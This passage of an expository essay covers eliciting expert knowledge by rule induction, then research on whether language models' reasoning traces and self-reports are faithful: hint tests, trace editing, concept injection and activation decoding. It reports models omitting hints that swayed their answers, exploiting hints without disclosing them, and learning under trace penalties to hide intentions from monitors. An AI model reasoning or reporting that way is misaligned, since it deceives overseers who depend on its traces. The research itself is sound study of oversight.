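The pathologists' score depended partly on how the researchers had translated their statements. Michalski and colleagues describe a plant with mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. Mildew on the lower surface is an important sign of downy mildew, and they say that if any important sign is missing, the disease is probably something else. But the program averaged the important signs, so a missing one lowered the score only a little. Downy mildew scored .79 and stayed on the list as an alternative to powdery mildew, which scored .90. If the program had used the lowest value instead of the average, it would have eliminated downy mildew, as a pathologist presumably would.

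The researchers gave the pathologists' rules a richer notation than the induced ones and chose averaging because it worked best in their experiments, so they were not trying to handicap the pathologists. But they assumed that the important signs should count for 80 percent of the score and the confirming ones for 20 percent, which no pathologist had said. Uhrik (1982), in *PLANT/ds Revisited*, found that the program also mishandled missing information, whichever set of rules it used.

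A copying error may also have made the pathologists' rules perform worse. Edwards noticed that their rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, although all ten archived cases of it had above-normal rainfall. Either the pathologists were wrong about the disease, or someone had reversed a "greater than" sign. The archived data can't be used to tell which, because they also contain errors. For example, 144 plants that had fallen over are recorded as having normal stems, and Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules from the archive.

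Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that the induction program, AQ11, already contained knowledge the researchers had obtained from specialists, so the study did not compare learning from cases alone with learning from experts alone.

Ben-David and Mandel ran a purer test, though with students instead of experts. Each student graded about a hundred imaginary lecturers on a five-point scale, based on four attributes such as teaching method and attitude toward students. They then wrote if-then rules to match their own grades. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour for the rules, and only 14 of 39 completed them to their own satisfaction. The researchers trained a neural network on 70 percent of each student's grades and had it predict the rest. It did so better than the student's own rules for all 14 students. A regression equation,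 like those psychologists use to estimate a judge's weights, also predicted better than the rules on average.

This supports Michie's view that people can make decisions more easily than they can state rules for them. But the students had no chance to try out their rules and correct them, and Jacobsen's improvement suggests that doing so would have helped.

### What the expert still has to say

When a specialist labels a bearing "replace", she is describing the bearing and not her own thinking, so the label is not a verbal report. But someone also has to choose the attributes for the table's columns, such as noise, heat and grease, and Michie knew of no source for these except the specialist. When she names the attributes that matter, she is making a general statement about how she judges bearings, which is the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted least.

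Michie thought experts had no trouble naming relevant measurements, even if they also named some that turned out not to matter. ID3 can leave those out, as it left out noise. A missing attribute is much harder to notice. In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Bloomfield asks why experts who cannot fully explain their decisions should be able to list everything their decisions depend on.

Bratko and Michie replied in *Some comments on rule induction* that induction can help to find the gaps. Suppose the engineer had left grease out of the table. Bearings 4 and 5 would then both be listed as quiet and hot, but one is labeled "replace" and the other "keep". No rule could separate them, so the engineer would ask the specialist how they differed, and she would probably remember the grease. She would still be giving a verbal report, but about two bearings in front of her. In *More comments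 on rule induction*, Bloomfield objected that any attribute that happens to separate the two cases will remove the contradiction. To know whether that attribute is the right one, the expert has to reflect on her reasons, which induction was supposed to make unnecessary.

The gain criterion makes this worse because it is biased toward attributes with many possible values. Quinlan describes a medical problem in which this bias led the algorithm to select the patient's age, divided into nine ranges, over attributes that specialists considered more relevant. If the engineer had included each bearing's serial number, it would have had the maximum gain of 1, since every bearing has its own number. The resulting tree would classify all eight bearings correctly but would be useless for classifying a new one. The specialist would reject a serial number immediately, but she might accept a more plausible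 attribute that was equally irrelevant.

Somebody also has to choose the cases. An engineer can use old records, which show how common each kind of case is but may contain few or no rare ones. Or he can ask the specialist for instructive examples, as Michie proposed, but then he depends on her knowing what kinds of case there are. Bloomfield doubted that experts could do this reliably. Bratko and Michie replied that experts were regularly found to do so, and cited the soybean study. Michie had a commercial interest, which he declared, as a director of the company that sold the induction program Bloomfield was criticizing. The soybean study shows that induction can work well with a few hundred cases of 15 known diseases, but not that another specialist will remember to include a case like the freshly greased bearing.

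### Copying recorded actions

If an engineer records what a skilled person does, the person doesn't even have to label cases. In Michie's example of a robot cyclist, the engineer would choose what to measure and how often, then record a person riding a bicycle. Each recorded moment would be a case, with the measurements as its attributes and the rider's next movement as its label.

In the early 1990s Michie, Claude Sammut and others did this with people flying a simulated light aircraft. They recorded the state of the plane and the pilot's control movements, and from these records induced decision trees that could fly the plane. This method, known as behavioral cloning, suits skills that people can't put into words, because the pilot doesn't have to explain anything or even decide what counts as an example.

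The researcher still has to decide what the pilot could have been responding to. If a pilot watches the horizon and the researcher records only the instruments, the tree can at best use an instrument reading that roughly tracks the horizon. The researcher must also allow for the pilot's reaction time, or the tree will link each movement to readings from the wrong moment. A good pilot seldom gets into trouble, so the recordings may contain few examples of recovering from it. A clone that drifts slightly off course can then soon reach a situation that the recordings don't cover.

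### Errors in the labels

If the specialist mislabels a case, an algorithm designed to fit every case will build a rule around her mistake. Quinlan illustrates this with 14 cases and a correct tree of eight nodes, counting both questions and conclusions. When he changed one label, the smallest tree that fitted all the cases had 12 nodes. In the bearing example, the rule about grease depends entirely on bearing 5, so if the specialist had written "keep" there by accident, the rule would reflect only that error.

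Quinlan's remedy was to have the program ignore an attribute unless a statistical test showed, with 99 percent confidence for example, that it was related to the label. The test requires far more than eight cases, so with only the eight bearings the program would ignore even heat.

He then tried the improved program on 551 chess cases, replacing some of the labels with random ones. Replacing 10 percent would have made only roughly 5 percent of the labels wrong, because about half of the replacements would have matched the originals by chance. The program's error rate was 5.5 percent with 10 percent of the labels replaced and 9.9 percent with 20 percent replaced. So scattered labeling mistakes did not ruin the rules, but they added errors at about the same rate as the mistakes occurred.

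A consistent mistake is more dangerous because the program can learn it. If the specialist wrongly condemns every noisy bearing, noise will easily pass the statistical test, and the program will condemn noisy bearings too. Michie reports that EARL, an induced system for diagnosing faults in electrical transformers, agreed with the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases, but it could have learned a consistent mistake from that expert.

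The engineer can avoid copying the specialist's mistakes by labeling the cases with what actually happened. Michie gives the example of Helmut Braun, a student whose project was to predict the Dow Jones stock index. Braun tried learning from several years of a professional forecaster's predictions and, separately, from what the index had done. Michie expected the actual movements to produce better predictions in general. The engineer could cut open each bearing and label it by the wear he finds. The rules might then be more accurate than the specialist, but they would no longer be evidence of how she judges bearings.

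### Predicting the expert and describing her thinking

Even when the specialist supplies all the labels, the induced rules may not describe how she chose them. Suppose she listens to every bearing first. She replaces a noisy bearing if it is hot, but a quiet one only if it is hot and nobody has greased it today. She would give the eight bearings exactly the labels in the table, but ID3's rules don't include noise. She and ID3 would disagree only about noisy, hot bearings greased that day, which she would replace and ID3 would keep. If such bearings are rare, the program's decisions could match hers for months.

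Bloomfield gives a clearer example of the difference. He gave Expert-Ease, a commercial program related to ID3, points on a graph, some of which lay on the line where X equals Y. A person would sort them by checking whether the two numbers were the same. The program divided the graph into blocks, which classified the points it had been given but could easily misclassify new ones. Bratko and Michie replied that the program would have found the simple rule if it had been given "X equals Y" as an attribute. They were right, but this means that the form of an induced rule depends heavily on which attributes people supply, and is therefore poor evidence of how an expert thinks.

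Michie worried about induced rules that people could not understand. Quinlan had used ID3 to produce a tree for recognizing when one side in a chess endgame was about to lose its knight. The computer took 34 seconds to build the tree, which ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan had written by hand after months of work. But a chess master could make no sense of the tree. Michie thought such rules might be acceptable in some applications, but not in the control software for a nuclear power station. They also conflicted with his definition of an expert system, which had to explain its decisions in terms an expert could relate to.

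Michie's solution was to divide a large problem into smaller ones and induce a short rule for each. WILLARD, a program that forecast severe thunderstorms, had 30 such rules, derived from about 140 examples, and could explain its forecasts. Michie also wanted experts to inspect the rules as they emerged, and to add examples or edit the rules until they were satisfied.

An expert who understands a rule can check whether it is true, but her approval is weak evidence that she had been using it. Bloomfield warned that a rule can seem plausible to an expert who has never used it, and Slovic's stockbroker readily explained patterns in his decisions once he had seen them on a graph. Jacobsen approved of the induced soybean rules so strongly that he replaced his own with them. If he then diagnosed plants by those rules, they would have come to describe his thinking well, but only because he had read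 them.

The engineer could test whether the specialist follows the tree's rules by hiding the attributes and letting her ask for them one at a time. If she uses ID3's rules, she should ask about heat first, never ask about noise, and stop as soon as she learns that a bearing is cool. Even if she asks about noise every time, she may not be using the answer, as Harries found with doctors who looked up details that had no effect on their prescriptions. The engineer would then need to ask her to label bearings that differ only in noise and see whether her label changes.

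## Reasoning that language models write before they answer

An engineer can also test a language model by changing one detail of a question and seeing whether the answer changes. Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, so the engineer can then check whether the reasoning includes that detail.

A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To answer a question, it calculates how likely each possible token is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working toward an answer. At first, people got traces mainly by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. Companies now train models to write long traces through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tendencies led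 to good results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models trained this way learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

### Writing steps down and thinking aloud

A trace can look much like a think-aloud protocol, false starts included, but a model uses the trace more like a calculation worked out on paper. When the model writes 144, the number becomes part of the text from which it calculates everything that follows. By contrast, the woman multiplying 36 by 24 already has the number in short-term memory when she says "one forty-four", and would have had it if she had kept quiet.

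The model also performs a long series of calculations to choose each token, and the intermediate results never appear in the text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether these calculations could replace the written steps. They swapped the traces for rows of dots, which gave the model as much room to calculate but nothing useful to read, and found no gain in accuracy. Newer models do benefit from filler text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes experiments by Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 percent on questions that required it to link three facts. The counting was unrelated to the questions, so the improvement must have come from calculations that the text did not show.

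Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning accurately and completely reflects what produced its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons for it. A model may also need the extra computation that writing allows, while the words describe something else. Because no single test detects every kind of failure, they recommend that companies publish results from several.

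### Adding a hint

The most common test has the same logic as Nisbett and Wilson's experiments. The researcher introduces an influence, confirms that it changed the answer, and checks whether the explanation includes it. With an invented question about pumps, the test might go like this:

1. The researcher describes a pump that vibrates, rattles and has a hot housing, and offers four diagnoses: (A) a worn bearing, (B) a blocked inlet, (C) a loose guard and (D) a bent shaft. The model answers B.
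2. The researcher starts again with the same question, but adds that a professor of engineering believes the answer is A. The model answers A.
3. The researcher reads the second trace. It states that vibration and heat are signs of friction, that a worn bearing causes friction, and that the answer is therefore A.

The trace never mentions the professor, so the researcher counts it as unfaithful. The researcher would have counted it as faithful if it had included the professor's opinion as a reason for choosing A. Everything in it about pumps is true in either case.

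Nisbett and Wilson could not test the same student both with and without the word pairs. But a researcher can give a model the same question twice, and the model retains nothing from the first attempt. Some answers may still change by chance, because the programs that run models often pick tokens partly at random. Researchers can reduce this variation by having the program always pick the most likely token.

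Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern in their position. These features changed the models' answers, but the traces contained other reasons, much as shoppers praised the quality of the rightmost stockings.

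In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write long traces. When a hint had changed the answer, 25 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39 percent of DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged it. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long trace is not a sign that nothing is missing.

Young repeated the test in March 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, all of which pointed to wrong answers. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

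| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Traces that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The grading program expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

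These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. The judge, another language model, decided whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. Young also tried a looser method that accepted any trace containing a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models. This raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. Nearly all of the traces in the professor case seem to have mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the opinion as a basis for the answer. Harries found a similar gap among doctors, who looked at details that had no effect on their prescriptions, though the doctors overstated an influence and the models' traces understated one.

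The wording of the hints probably matters too. Young measured a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests the rate was higher because the newer hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model itself may have changed.

Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. This may be because a model can usually find a valid argument for a correct answer, and once the trace contains that argument, the hint seems unnecessary. If so, the test is most likely to find omissions where they harm the answer least.

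People who use a model often see only its final answer, which leaves out much more than the reasoning trace does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither. An engineer who reads only the answer therefore gets a justification of the result, much like one who interviews a specialist after the work is done, even if a better record of the process exists.

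### Editing the trace

In the second test, researchers change the written reasoning instead of the question. If the answer stays the same when they shorten the reasoning or put a mistake in it, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues give the example of a word problem about an imaginary people. Thirty percent of them own a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. In its trace, the model multiplied .24 by .3 and correctly chose 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed the 24 percent in the trace to 20 percent and had the model continue from there. It calculated 6 percent, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67 percent. The model used the figure in the trace even though the question still contained the right one.

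Lanham and colleagues also cut traces off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems like this one, but less than 10 percent on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model was right about 96 percent of the time with or without a trace. When another model reworded the traces, accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the benefit came from the meaning of the steps rather than their wording.

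A trace may be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because the model could have gone through the same steps in its internal calculations and then written them down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate record of those calculations to compare with the text. Psychologists have the same difficulty checking a protocol, except where they can use something like eye movements.

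The two tests can also give different results for the same trace. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The researchers took traces that had failed the hint test, replaced each with three dots, and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. In the pump example, the professor's opinion may have led the model to consider friction, and the reasoning about friction may then have produced the answer. The trace would be a true account of the later steps, and removing it might well change the answer. The hint test measures completeness, so it can miss what is veridical in a trace. The omission still matters, though, because someone who read the trace would not learn that the professor's opinion had made a difference.

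### Results from August to November 2026

Hints in exam questions are artificial, and models now often work with information they retrieve from email or other programs. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 models on questions that people with different values would answer differently, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each question came with evidence of what the user preferred, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a program that fetches email. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

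Gema and colleagues measured how often the trace stated a decision to tailor the answer, counting only answers that followed the preference. This is a stricter standard than checking whether the trace mentioned the preference. If 50 of 100 answers followed the preference and 20 of those 50 traces stated the decision, the rate would be 40 percent.

For all 15 models, the rate was between 8 and 77 percentage points lower when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The wording was identical, so the content of the evidence can't explain the difference. The rate was also lower for raw material than for summaries, but there the wording had to change, which may account for some of that difference. Eleven of the models were tested separately on identifying the preference from the evidence alone, and all eleven were right more than 80 percent of the time. So they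 could generally work out the preference, even when their traces did not state a decision to follow it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between the tool and the user's message.

OpenAI's September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra also found that traces left out influences. A second model read only the trace and tried to work out what Astra had done, such as whether an added hint had affected its answer or which steps it had taken to solve a problem. The second model found this harder with Astra's traces than with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's were shorter and more often nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, much of the difference between the two models disappeared, especially for longer traces.

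It persisted on health questions to which the testers had added a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the traces contained what looked like independent reasons. Astra's final answers to these questions did cite the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a reader had good reason to check both the trace and the answer. Recent models also say more often that they suspect they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they would write the same traces in ordinary use.

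Results from different companies are hard to compare. In November 2026, Davies and Bearman reported that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic published some, but used different methods. In its own tests, Anthropic consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

### Problems too hard to solve without writing

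Researchers who defend the use of traces reply that most hint tests use questions a model could answer without writing anything. In 2025 Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that traces are more informative when a task is so hard that the model has to write down its steps. A model can follow a professor's opinion in a single step, so it doesn't have to write about it. But if a problem takes more steps than the model can complete internally, it has to write down intermediate results for later steps to use.

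The argument resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of heeded information. Like a think-aloud report, a model's trace contains the results it needs for later steps, but not how it calculated each one. The trace can be more complete than a spoken report, though, because a model that needs the trace as its memory has to write down a number that the woman multiplying 36 by 24 could hold in mind without saying.

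This is a good reason to trust the steps that appear in the trace for a hard problem, but a weaker reason to think the trace is complete. Suppose a model could solve a problem by two methods, and a comment in the question tips it toward one of them. The model would have to write down the steps of that method, but not why it chose them over the other method's. Duncker's remark that a protocol is reliable only for what it contains would apply here too.

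As models improve, they also need to write a trace for fewer tasks. Lanham and colleagues had models add between two and sixteen numbers, and found that larger models more often gave the same answer with and without a trace. All the models also did so more often on easier sums. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing a trace, it could still do many more tasks than earlier models. Similarly, in Anderson's theory, a student who practices no longer needs to copy an example step by step. An engineer who relies on a model's traces would therefore have to check whether his problems are still hard enough for each new model to need them.

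### Rewarding or penalizing the trace

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for its answer regardless of the reasoning it wrote first. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that such training made reasoning traces somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement soon leveled off. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more and more but disclosed this in their traces less than 2 percent of the time, because the training gave them no reason to mention it.

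A company could instead reward the trace itself. Young cites work by Wang and colleagues in which training models to reason consistently narrowed the gap between the models' stated and actual reasoning. But rewarding consistency can also reinforce traces that lead to the answer while omitting the hint that produced it, so researchers would still need to test the trained model with hints.

Penalizing undesirable content is riskier. Davies and Bearman, citing a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, warn that such penalties can teach a model to leave its intentions out of the trace without changing what it does. Similarly, if an engineer scolded the pump specialist every time she mentioned a hunch, she would soon stop mentioning hunches but might keep using them, and his records would no longer show when she did.

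Avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep traces informative. OpenAI was fairly confident that its training had put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's traces, yet the traces revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of that decline may have occurred because Astra needed to write less.

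## Language models' reports about their internal processes

Researchers can also ask a model how it reached an answer that it gave without writing a trace. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at around 92. Another worked out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the two paths gave the correct answer, 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

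This looks very much like an answer drawn from a causal theory, since anyone who went to school could have given it without knowing anything about the network. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. If so, the schoolbook answer describes the model's method less accurately than a person's, since a person probably did learn to add by carrying. The researchers acknowledge that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and one sum can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

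### Reporting preferences that researchers chose at random

To find out whether a model ever has more than general beliefs to go on, researchers need a question that general beliefs can't answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the human studies of stated and captured weights for this purpose. They invented 100 sets of preferences and gave each to a character with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to 100. The character always took the option with the higher score:

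Score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

The w's are the weights and the x's are the attributes on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 40 for ceiling height, and the condos are otherwise the same. A large condo with fairly high ceilings (.9 and .5) scores −54 + 20 = −34. A small one with low ceilings (.2 and .3) scores −12 + 12 = 0, so Macbeth chooses the small one, which few real buyers would do.

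The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights the models were using, which correlated .84 and .87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
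|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the new preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training in self-report | .74 | .75 |

For the last row, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

Because the weights were random, the models could not have inferred them from what people usually want. They also could not have inferred them by rereading their choices, which were in other conversations. The original models served as observers with the same general knowledge, and their reports were almost useless, so the trained models had information that those observers lacked. But these observers had less information than the ones in Morris and colleagues' human study, who saw all of a person's choices. An outsider who had seen Macbeth's 50 choices could have estimated his weights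 too.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the training may have given the models a tendency to state the right weights without examining anything when asked. Such a stored self-description can be accurate and useful, but it could become outdated if later training changed the models' choices without changing the description.

Training in self-report also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had trained into them, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlations rose from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because the weights behind these preferences were not random. A model's general beliefs about Valjean could have shaped both its choices and its report, and the training may only have taught it to express such beliefs as numbers.

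In a follow-up study, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside the network for the source of accurate reports. They trained a large Qwen3 model to make similar choices but not to report on itself. Partway through training, its choices matched the intended weights well (.82), but its reports hardly matched the weights it was using (.25). Later the figures were .92 and .83, so the model learned to apply its preferences well before it learned to report them. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but did not learn to report.

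Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each newly trained part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity averaged .34 in the models that reported accurately and .08 in the others. This counts against the idea that accurate reports come from a description wholly separate from what produces the choices. It doesn't show that the models observed themselves choosing, because one stored preference could produce both the choice and the report.

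### Concept injection

Instead of training a preference into a model, researchers can plant a temporary internal state and ask about it. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered these directly, a technique he calls concept injection. It works like this:

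1. The researcher records the model's activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for the same request about other words. The remainder roughly represents bread.
2. He tells the model that he may inject a "thought" into its network, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model reads the question and answers, he adds the bread pattern to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength. On control trials he adds nothing.

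Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates what he calls introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the internal state is true | The model describes carrying the 1 when it didn't |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The model correctly calls itself a language model because its training taught it to |
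| Internality | The state affects the report directly, and not through text the model has already written | The model notices that it keeps mentioning bread |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state as a state before describing it | The model begins "I am thinking about" and the injection supplies the next word |

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in his tests, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the most favorable layer and strength. It reported no injections in 100 control trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from the word in its own answer. The injections didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

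Most trials failed, some of them oddly. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested it had detected the injection. He concedes that he did not directly demonstrate that the model met the fourth criterion, and that it may have invented the details it added about how the thoughts felt.

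Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the activation pattern for "bread" before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore seems to depend partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text, so a planted state can produce a false account.

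### Whether detecting a change is introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such experiments don't establish introspection in a strong sense. They say the model must have privileged access, meaning that an outsider who sees only the input could not do as well. The model must also represent something about its own states, not merely react to them.

Singh and colleagues found that one line of research failed the first requirement. In earlier experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, a model was given sentences labeled according to its own activations and had to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial encoding of the words, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. When they removed the connection between the labels and the meaning of the sentences, the model did little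 better than it would have by always giving the more common label. As with the readers of the job applicant's file, the model's correct answers did not show that it had any information an observer lacked.

Concept injection meets the first requirement because it leaves the text unchanged. But altering a model's activations also puts it in an unusual state, and the model could be detecting only that something is unusual. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which could tell injections from ordinary trials, often reported an injection on these trials too. They might have done so because it was the closest answer available, so the researchers next let them choose between altered text, altered activations and no change. Llama performed near chance,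 and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had changed.

The researchers could not run this test on the Claude models Lindsey had used, which might have passed. They thought passing would still not meet the second requirement. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold, and often be right without representing anything about itself.

A model may also detect a change without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 percent of injections at the best layer, but it named no more than 13.9 percent of the concepts correctly at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones often came much later. When the researchers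 stopped the injection before the model began to answer, the model detected about as many injections but mentioned the right concept less often, especially after injections at later layers. So the injection may have pushed the model toward the right word while it was writing, without the model recognizing the concept.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The comparison works well for the wrong guesses, since "apple" is a ready answer, much like the students' remark that Tide was the best-known detergent. The evidence that Qwen detected injected thoughts was not always convincing either. At one of the settings where detection looked most genuine, Qwen also reported, in 29 percent of trials, feeling as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so the researchers still believe that some detection was real.

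### Replies from inside the network

Later studies examined how a change in activations becomes an answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also found separate mechanisms for detecting and identifying an injection. It attributes detection to features of the network that respond to the injection and suppress others that would produce the default answer, "no".

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a stricter task. They altered the activations at one of ten words, or at none, and asked the model to choose the affected word or "none". The models averaged 54, 44 and 66 percent correct on altered trials, where a random choice among the ten words would have scored 10 percent. The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between words. One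 group influenced whether the model reported a change, and the other helped select the location.

Zou and colleagues reply to Singh that detecting an anomaly is introspective access if the report depends on an internal change and does more than put that change into words. Their experiment supports the first condition, since the text never changed and resetting the first group of heads suppressed the reports. The rest of the dispute is largely about what "introspection" should mean. The scores overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in earlier trials.

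The location of a change to a model's activations may also be very easy to find. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, then trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from activations at the end of the prompt. Even before training, when the model's parameters were still random, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance. After full pretraining, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model's own answers were right 89.6 percent of the time. A model could therefore do well on this task by detecting one obvious trace of the change, without any general ability to inspect its computation.

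A language model can have information about its internal processes without reporting it. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether their computation had changed, and none did better than chance. Yet in the two models where he had calibrated the strength of the changes, a classifier reading the same activations was right 95.8 and 75 percent of the time, so the activations evidently contained usable information that the models' answers left out. A model he trained for the task correctly identified all 100 altered trials and all 100 unaltered ones.

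### Translating activations into English

Researchers can also train a second system to describe a model's activations. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, uses two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

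Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what it does. They imagine a description that reads, in effect, "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half might be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second half could be false without making the reconstruction less accurate.

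Šekrst and Geld apply the debate about human reports to the autoencoder. Ericsson and Simon trusted reports of information a person was attending to during a task, but the autoencoder describes an activation after the computation is done. The researchers who swapped photographs could recognize a false explanation only because they had their own record of the choice. Šekrst and Geld don't conclude that all such reports are inventions. They cite a 2021 experiment by Rebouillat and colleagues in which people's reports of their choices combined internal evidence with feedback from a brain-computer interface. False feedback misled people more when the internal evidence was weak.

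The autoencoder's developers had some independent evidence. In one test, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word in the description to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from both versions of the description, and used the difference to alter the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests connect the activation with the behavior, but point out that the reconstruction score does not. The developers advise users to look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. This is harder to do for a hidden motive than for a rhyme, because there may be no independent record to check against.

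### Setting the internal state

Researchers can set a specific representation in a language model and then ask the model about it, so they know which state a true report should describe. As Ferrara points out, experimenters cannot do this with a person's mind.

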